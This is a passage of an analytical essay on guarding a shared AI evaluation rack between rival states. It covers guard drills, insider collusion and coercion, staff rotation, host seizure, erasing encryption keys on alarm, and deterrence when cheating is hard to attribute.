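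Running the same short check after every alarm would be safer than asking the guards whether the alarm seems serious. An opposed pair could go in, pull on every lock, read the seal numbers aloud and record them. At one alarm a day and five minutes a check, this would take a little over an hour over the whole run.

Combining protections helps less when one event can defeat them all. Suppose a guard misses 10 percent of wrong acts and the camera reviewers miss 20 percent. If their misses are independent, only 2 percent of wrong acts get past both. But if the technician's back blocks both views in 5 percent of wrong acts, at least 5 percent get past both, however carefully everyone looks. A power cut could also stop the cameras and the sensors together unless they have separate batteries.

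### Sixty drills without a miss

Suppose a state's guards catch all 60 tampering attempts planted in drills on the mock rack. If every attempt is equally hard and independent of the others, guards with a true miss rate of *m* have a (1 − *m*)^60 chance of doing this. The upper limit on their miss rate is the value of *m* that makes this chance 5 percent:

(1 − *m*)^60 = 0.05

*m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

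The state can then be 95 percent confident that the true miss rate is below about 5 percent. Dividing three by the number of drills is a quick way to get nearly the same limit. If the guards miss one attempt out of 60, the limit rises to about 7.7 percent.

The result applies only to the guards who took the test. If five guards share the 60 drills equally, each faces 12, and a perfect score shows only that an individual guard's miss rate is probably below 22 percent. The drills could fail to reveal one poor guard among four good ones. An attacker who knew the roster would wait for the poor guard's shift, which is another reason to draw guards at random.

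Friendly testers make the result look better than it should. A colleague who runs a drill usually knows what the guards have learned to spot, and may choose those attacks without meaning to. The colleague also has little to gain from embarrassing them. Suppose half of a real attacker's methods never appeared in the drills, and guards miss 40 percent of those. Even if they miss only 5 percent of the familiar ones, their overall miss rate is

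0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 40% = 22.5%

Guards also behave differently when they know they are being tested. Bunn describes exercises at American nuclear sites in which mock attackers carried laser-tag-style weapons. The exercises revealed weaknesses, but the defenders always knew when they were happening. Sixty attempts over a few days also make tampering seem common, and people find common things more easily than rare ones.

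The tests can become too easy without anyone intending it. Before the Minot incident, an inspection of a bomber unit's nuclear readiness sometimes required it to prepare only one aircraft. General Larry Welch, who led the Defense Science Board inquiry, told senators that the inspections no longer really demonstrated readiness because their scope had become "too thin" over time, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Inspections Lacking*.

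Bunn recommends that teams independent of the guard force design the exercises, because guards are unlikely to seriously consider that they might be shirking. Each state has suitable people among its professional specialists in breaking enclaves. They could invent attacks that the guards have never seen, schedule them for the dullest hour of the night shift and earn a bonus for every device they get past the guards. Most sessions should contain no attempt, so that the guards can't assume one is coming.

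Each state could test the people watching its cameras by inserting recorded clips of tampering into their video feeds. Airport security systems similarly insert fake images of weapons into X-ray scans to keep screeners alert. Viewers would have to report every clip as if it were real, and the system would tell them within seconds if it was a drill. With a longer delay, they might start ignoring real attacks because they assumed they were being tested again. Testing viewers this way is easier than planting devices in the real rack, which would be a bad idea because the other state could hardly tell a drill from an attack.

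## When guards collude, are coerced or are overruled by the host

Drills with dummy interposers can measure how often guards notice tampering, but not whether a guard who notices it will keep quiet because of a bribe or a threat. They also don't help if the host sends soldiers to overrule the guards.

### How many guards an attacker has to recruit

When both people in a pair serve the same government, as on an American missile crew, an outsider has to recruit both. In an opposed pair, states A and B each already have a guard beside the rack, so each needs to recruit only the other's guard. B could then steal A's weights, or A could falsify the results.

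Suppose, purely for illustration, that there is a 1 percent chance that B could recruit any particular one of A's guards. If ten of them take turns, serving one at a time, the chance that at least one is recruitable is

1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 9.6%

If two of A's guards have to serve together, B needs at least two recruitable guards among the ten, and the chance falls to

1 − 0.99^10 − 10 × 0.01 × 0.99^9 ≈ 0.4%

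A single guard per side therefore leaves A about 22 times more exposed to recruitment than two would.

B would still have to find a disloyal guard. If B picked a guard at random, it would have a 99 percent chance of picking a loyal one, who would presumably report the approach. But an intelligence service would look for guards with debts or grudges before approaching anyone.

The locks also limit what one recruited guard can do. A's recruited guard and B's guard carry the keys to the rack-room door, so together they could hide a receiver near the cage. But they couldn't reach a server without keys from A's safe, which two other officers would have to open. During a repair, when a server is open, A also has a hardware specialist in the room.

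The calculation assumes that each guard's weakness is independent of the others'. This assumption fails if one commander draws up the shifts and decides which complaints to pass on, because B could recruit that commander and have two pliable guards assigned to the same shift. The next table adds a 1 percent chance that B could recruit A's commander.

| Guards from A on duty together | Chance that B can recruit enough guards | Chance if B could also recruit the commander |
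|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.6% | 10.5% |
| 2 | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| 3 | 0.01% | 1.0% |

Adding a third guard makes recruitment almost 40 times less likely to succeed if the guards are independent, but hardly helps if the commander may be corrupt. In that case, A would do better to have someone other than the commander control the shift roster.

### Insiders who acted together

Security planners tend to discount conspiracies. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) cites a survey of nuclear security experts from most of the countries that hold weapons-usable material. Most of the experts thought a lone insider was a highly credible threat, but none said the same of a group. Yet conspiracies made up about 10 percent of cases in one database of insider crime. Guards committed 41 percent of the insider thefts at guarded sites outside the nuclear industry.

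The closest nuclear case is from 1998, when a group of insiders at one of Russia's largest weapons facilities tried to steal 18.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, potentially enough for a bomb. Russia's security service said it had foiled the plot.

The 2004 robbery of the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland shows how coercion can defeat a two-person rule. The bank's vault opened only if two managers worked together. Thieves dressed as police officers went to two managers' homes, kidnapped their families and forced the managers to help. They stole £26 million. Prosecutors later charged one manager with taking part willingly, but he was cleared. If the official account is right, the gang got around the rule by threatening two families instead of one.

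Background checks can't prevent this kind of coercion, because people who have done nothing wrong will act to protect their families. A could make coercion harder by keeping its guards' names secret and drawing them at random just before each shift, so that a gang wouldn't know whom to threaten. A could also give each guard a duress code that works like the normal code but silently alerts A's commander.

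Guards may also turn for the same reason at the same time. In October 1984, two of her bodyguards assassinated the Indian prime minister, Indira Gandhi. Both were Sikhs, and that June her government had mounted an operation against Sikh separatists in the Golden Temple at Amritsar. One was a longtime favorite of hers and the other had joined the team recently. An unpopular decision by A's government could similarly anger several of its guards, especially if they all came from one unit or region. This is a good reason to mix people from different backgrounds, as Cankaya suggests.

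Bunn and Sagan describe a 2004 finding by the Department of Energy's inspector general that managers had organized cheating in mock attacks on the Y-12 nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee. For years, the security contractor's managers had told the plant's security officers which buildings the attackers would target, sometimes three weeks ahead. They also swapped in their best-prepared guards, and several participants said that defenders had disabled the sensors that recorded hits. The contractor earned "outstanding" scores and $2.2 million in bonuses. Adding guards wouldn't have helped, since they all worked for the same managers.

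Data on commercial fraud cover more cases, though the crimes are less similar. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a study of 2,402 cases by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, reports a median loss of $55,000 when one person acted alone and $324,000 when three or more worked together. This may be because collusion makes bigger thefts possible, or because bigger thefts need more people. According to ASIS International's *Fraud Prevention Background Checks* (2026), 88 percent of the fraudsters had passed pre-employment checks without raising any concerns.

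### Rotation and random pairing

The IAEA, the international nuclear agency, warns in its guidance that the two-person rule works only if the partners don't become complacent, for example through long friendship. It recommends rotating the members of each team whenever possible.

*Staff Rotation* (Abbink, 1999) reports experimental evidence that changing partners reduces bribery. One student played a company and could offer a bribe of up to nine units of play money, later exchangeable for cash. Another played an official, who could accept the bribe and then choose an option that helped the company but cost everyone else in the session money. Each accepted bribe carried a 0.3 percent risk that both players would lose all their earnings. In some sessions, pairs stayed together for 30 rounds. In others, a computer randomly changed the pairs every round. Random pairing cut the average bribe by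 43.7 percent, from 2.93 units to 1.65, and reduced harmful decisions caused by bribery by about two-thirds.

Later experiments had broadly similar results. Fisar, Krčál and colleagues (2020), in *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle*, found that rotation didn't change the share of companies offering bribes, but officials accepted fewer. In *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, officials in both countries were less likely to do a favor in return for a bribe from a stranger.

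These results probably exaggerate what rotation could do for an evaluation rack. The players in Abbink's fixed pairs could build up trust over 30 rounds, whereas B needs A's guard to look away only once. Abbink acknowledges that bribery also occurs in one-off dealings, such as the choice of Olympic host cities. Evidence from real companies also supports rotation but is weaker. According to Porte Brown's *New Report Sheds Light on Recent Fraud Trends*, job rotation and mandatory vacations are associated with a 49 percent lower median loss in the fraud examiners' 2026 data, but companies that rotate staff may also be better run in other ways.

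Suppose B has recruited two of A's ten guards, and A posts two at a time. There are 45 possible pairs, so a random draw has a 2.2 percent chance of putting both recruits on duty for a particular repair. Over 28 shifts, however, the recruits have about a 47 percent chance of sharing at least one. B could wait for that shift and fake a fault that requires opening the cabinet. A should therefore draw the guards for a repair separately from those for regular shifts, after both commanders have signed the repair order.

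Rotation also has a drawback, because a larger roster gives B more people to approach. If each guard again has a 1 percent chance of being recruitable and one guard is on duty at a time, the chance that at least one is recruitable is 4.9 percent with five guards and 18 percent with 20. For a two-week test, A should vary the pairs without adding many people.

### Separate reporting lines

A guard who suspects a colleague needs a way to report it to someone other than their shared commander, who may be involved. Tips uncovered 43 percent of the frauds in the ACFE study, and more than half of the tips came from employees. A could give its guards a direct line to an office in its capital that has no say over their pay or promotion.

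People under suspicion shouldn't be able to see what that office knows. Robert Hanssen, who spied for Russia while working at the FBI, searched the bureau's internal database for his own name to check whether he was under investigation. At the shared site, A's commander shouldn't have access to reports about A's team.

Separate offices can also miss a warning because each relies on the other. In 2009, an American army major, Nidal Hasan, killed 13 people at Fort Hood. Counterterrorism officers in San Diego had already found his emails to a suspected terrorist, but according to Bunn and Sagan, the San Diego and Washington offices each believed the other was monitoring his messages, and neither was. If A's guards report to two agencies, one named official should read everything from both. That official could also be corrupt, so they shouldn't control the roster.

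These cases show how a single chain of command can hide wrongdoing, but not how much a second one would help, so they support separate reporting only indirectly.

### When the host cuts the power or sends troops

Two guards can't stop a host that sends soldiers. The host may not need soldiers, because it controls the roads, the electricity and the police.

The United States faced a version of this problem in July 2016 at Incirlik, a Turkish air base where it reportedly stored about 50 nuclear bombs. *U.S. Nuclear Weapons in Turkey* (Woolf, 2016) reports that after a failed military coup, the Turkish government arrested several senior officers from the base and cut its power for nearly a week. The base's Turkish commander was among those arrested. WGBH's *Power finally restored at Turkey's key air base for US operations* (2017) reports that the base was also sealed off for several hours, with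 no flights allowed out, and ran on backup generators until power returned. The Los Angeles Times' *How a stockpile of America's nuclear weapons got tangled up* (2016) adds that the 3,000 American service members there had orders to stay inside the gates.

American forces guarded the bombs in underground vaults inside aircraft shelters. Woolf reported that most experts considered the bombs generally secure. They were heavy and about 12 feet long, so an intruder would have struggled to move them, and they reportedly had permissive action links. But these protections are meant to delay an intruder until security forces regain control. Some commentators thought a determined group with inside help might eventually defeat them. Others replied that American and NATO forces would meanwhile be using every means to recover the weapon.

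The two sides also disagreed about whether the bombs should stay. The Stimson Center in Washington questioned whether it was wise to leave them there, while the response in Ankara and among some American diplomats was "simply puzzlement". The Federation of American Scientists' *Urgent* later argued that by waiting too long, officials had made the choice between nuclear security and abandoning Turkey "unnecessarily stark". Moving the bombs elsewhere in Europe would have required another host country's approval.

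Unlike the Americans at Incirlik, State A can destroy the copy of its weights at the site and lose only time, because it has another copy at home.

### Erasing the keys on alarm

Unlike the locks at Incirlik, which had to hold until help arrived, the locks around an evaluation rack would have to hold only until the rack had erased its secrets. It can do this in a fraction of a second by destroying the 32-byte key that decrypts the drives. A must not keep a spare copy of that key anywhere in the building.

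The AI chips' working memory needs clearing too, because it holds the weights in usable form. The checked wipe at the end of a test would take tens of minutes, but the chips can overwrite their own memory in about a second if nobody checks the result. The rack should then cut the power so that anything the overwrite missed fades. The doors only have to keep soldiers out until the data has faded. Doors that take 20 minutes to force would probably be enough, but the two states should measure beforehand how long the data takes to fade on the actual chips.

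If the rack erased its keys after every alarm, one false alarm a day would force A to reload its model about 14 times during the two-week run, making the test impossible to finish. The rack could instead erase its keys only when a sensor on the rack-room door and another on the cage go off within five minutes of each other. If each sensor independently gives one false alarm a day, an accidental erasure would happen about once in 144 days, or with roughly a 9 percent chance during the run. A's guard should also have a button to erase the keys, since a person may recognize a raid before the second sensor goes off.

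A power cut is harder to deal with. If losing power triggers an erasure, the host can end any test by cutting the power, and a host friendly to A could do this to spare A a bad result. If losing power doesn't trigger an erasure, the host could cut it to disable the sensors and then break in. The rack should therefore have its own generator and fuel, with a battery reserved for the erasure mechanism. If the generator also fails, the mechanism should erase the keys.

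Erasure also doesn't protect against a host that works covertly. The essay *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* points out that a government may not need to enter a data center. In 2023 the United States issued more than 11,000 national security letters, which demand records and prevent a cloud company that receives one from telling the customer. A host could use similar powers to make a building contractor reveal the cable routes or install something behind a wall without setting off an alarm. The host's staff and contractors should therefore have no unescorted access beyond the corridor.

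The host could also detain A's guards and demand the weights from A's government in exchange for their release. Erasing the rack wouldn't help the guards, and A would have to rely on diplomacy, as it would for detained embassy staff.

### Deterring a state that wants to avoid exposure

A state that bribes a guard is a covert adversary because it hopes nobody will find out, whereas a host that storms the building has accepted that everyone will know.

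In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Aumann and Lindell measure protection against a covert adversary by a deterrence factor, the minimum chance that the honest parties will detect an attempt to cheat. In one of their methods, one party prepares two encrypted versions of a calculation, and the other party opens one at random to check it and uses the other. Someone who rigs one version gets caught half the time. If there are ten versions and all but one are opened, the chance rises to 90 percent. Taking apart randomly chosen spare memory modules works on much the same principle.

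Aumann and Lindell guarantee only a fair chance that a cheater will be exposed. The cheater may still obtain the other party's secrets.

Let *d* be the chance of detection, *C* the cost of exposure and *G* the gain from succeeding. If A falsifies the scores and B detects it, B throws them out and A gains nothing. Deterrence works when

*d* × *C* > (1 − *d*) × *G*

If B steals the weights, it keeps them even after A finds out, so the condition is stricter:

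*d* × *C* > *G*

With a 90 percent chance of detection, a penalty slightly larger than a ninth of the gain would deter A from falsifying scores, but deterring B from stealing the weights would take a penalty at least 11 percent larger than the gain. Even certain detection wouldn't deter B if the weights were worth more to it than any penalty A could impose.

B can also come to have less to lose from exposure during the test. If B has already decided to leave the agreement, threatening to end it would do little to deter B. A government that expects bad relations anyway might accept a few years of them in exchange for a leading model. Deterrence is therefore a useful addition to locks and erasure for protecting weights, but a poor substitute for them.

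### Alarms that either side can dispute

Exposure hurts the accused only if others believe the accusation. If a sensor on the cage goes off and A accuses B, B can say the sensor malfunctioned. If the sensor gives one false alarm a day, that explanation will usually be true, so B can also use it when it is false. A could also stage an alarm to escape a bad result.

Cankaya calls the difficulty of telling a malfunction from a deliberate violation the attribution problem. If a state knows it can blame its cheating on a malfunction, deterrence weakens. But if the other state treats every technical error as a deliberate violation, the agreement will soon collapse.

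Let *q* be the chance that the victim of detected cheating can prove who did it. The expected penalty then falls from *d* × *C* to *d* × *q* × *C*. B can still throw out suspicious scores without proof, so A's gain from falsifying them depends only on whether B detects a problem. The next table shows how large the penalty must be when the chance of detection is 80 percent.

| Attempt | Penalty needed if the victim can always prove it | Penalty needed if the victim can prove one case in four |
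|---|---|---|
| A falsifies the scores | More than 0.25 times the gain | More than the gain |
| B steals the weights | More than 1.25 times the gain | More than 5 times the gain |

Poor evidence makes both penalties four times as large. B could perhaps accept that for its scores, because it can repeat the test, but a penalty five times the value of a leading AI model is hard to imagine.

Detecting sabotage is often easier than identifying the saboteur. In 2014, an insider at the Doel-4 nuclear plant in Belgium drained the lubricant from a turbine, shutting the plant for months and causing hundreds of millions of dollars in damage. Investigators had not identified the culprit when the Nautilus Institute's *Scenarios of insider threats to Japan's nuclear facilities and materials* described the case. The IAEA notes that a nonviolent insider may risk detection but probably won't risk identification.

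An alarm needs other evidence to confirm it. In 2012, three protesters crossed four fences at the Y-12 plant and set off several detectors. A new detection system had been producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the cameras used to check them had been broken for months. No guard went to look until the protesters had spent some time hammering on a building that stored weapons-grade uranium. At a shared site, the model should stop running whenever the cameras covering the cage fail, because an alarm during that time would prove very little.

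In Aumann and Lindell's cryptographic model, the honest parties may accuse someone only if that person really cheated, but they can't prove it to outsiders. *Public Verifiability in the Covert Model (Almost) for Free* (2015) says this limitation prevents the use of such methods in many practical settings. It builds on a 2012 scheme by Asharov and Orlandi that produces a proof of cheating any third party can check. A door sensor can't produce that kind of proof, but A and B can get closer to it if each state's computer signs every sensor reading and camera file as it arrives and sends a fingerprint of it to a neutral body, so that neither state can change its record afterward.

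The two states should also learn what ordinary malfunctions look like. They could run the rack for two weeks with a harmless public model and record every alarm and its cause. If the trial averaged one alarm a day, 25 or more in the next two weeks would happen by chance in only about one of every 200 two-week periods. A sudden increase might mean someone was rehearsing, since the IAEA warns that insiders may set off alarms to study the response. Counting alarms wouldn't reveal an attacker who set off only one.

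Cankaya wants rivals to agree in advance on an investigation that goes deeper in stages and ends with a finding of either technical error or malice. The guards could first check the locks at the rack together. If that didn't settle the matter, both states would hand over their recordings of the relevant hour. Specialists from both states would then open the server under the repair procedure, and finally a laboratory that both accept would examine the suspect part. Each stage would have a deadline, and a state that refused to continue would lose the dispute.

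Some investigations will still be inconclusive. A should then erase its weights and treat every key on the rack as stolen, while B discards any results it no longer trusts. Neither state should be penalized for a single unexplained alarm. If the run can't continue, it should count as abandoned, so that A can't repeatedly avoid bad results by staging alarms that nobody can explain.
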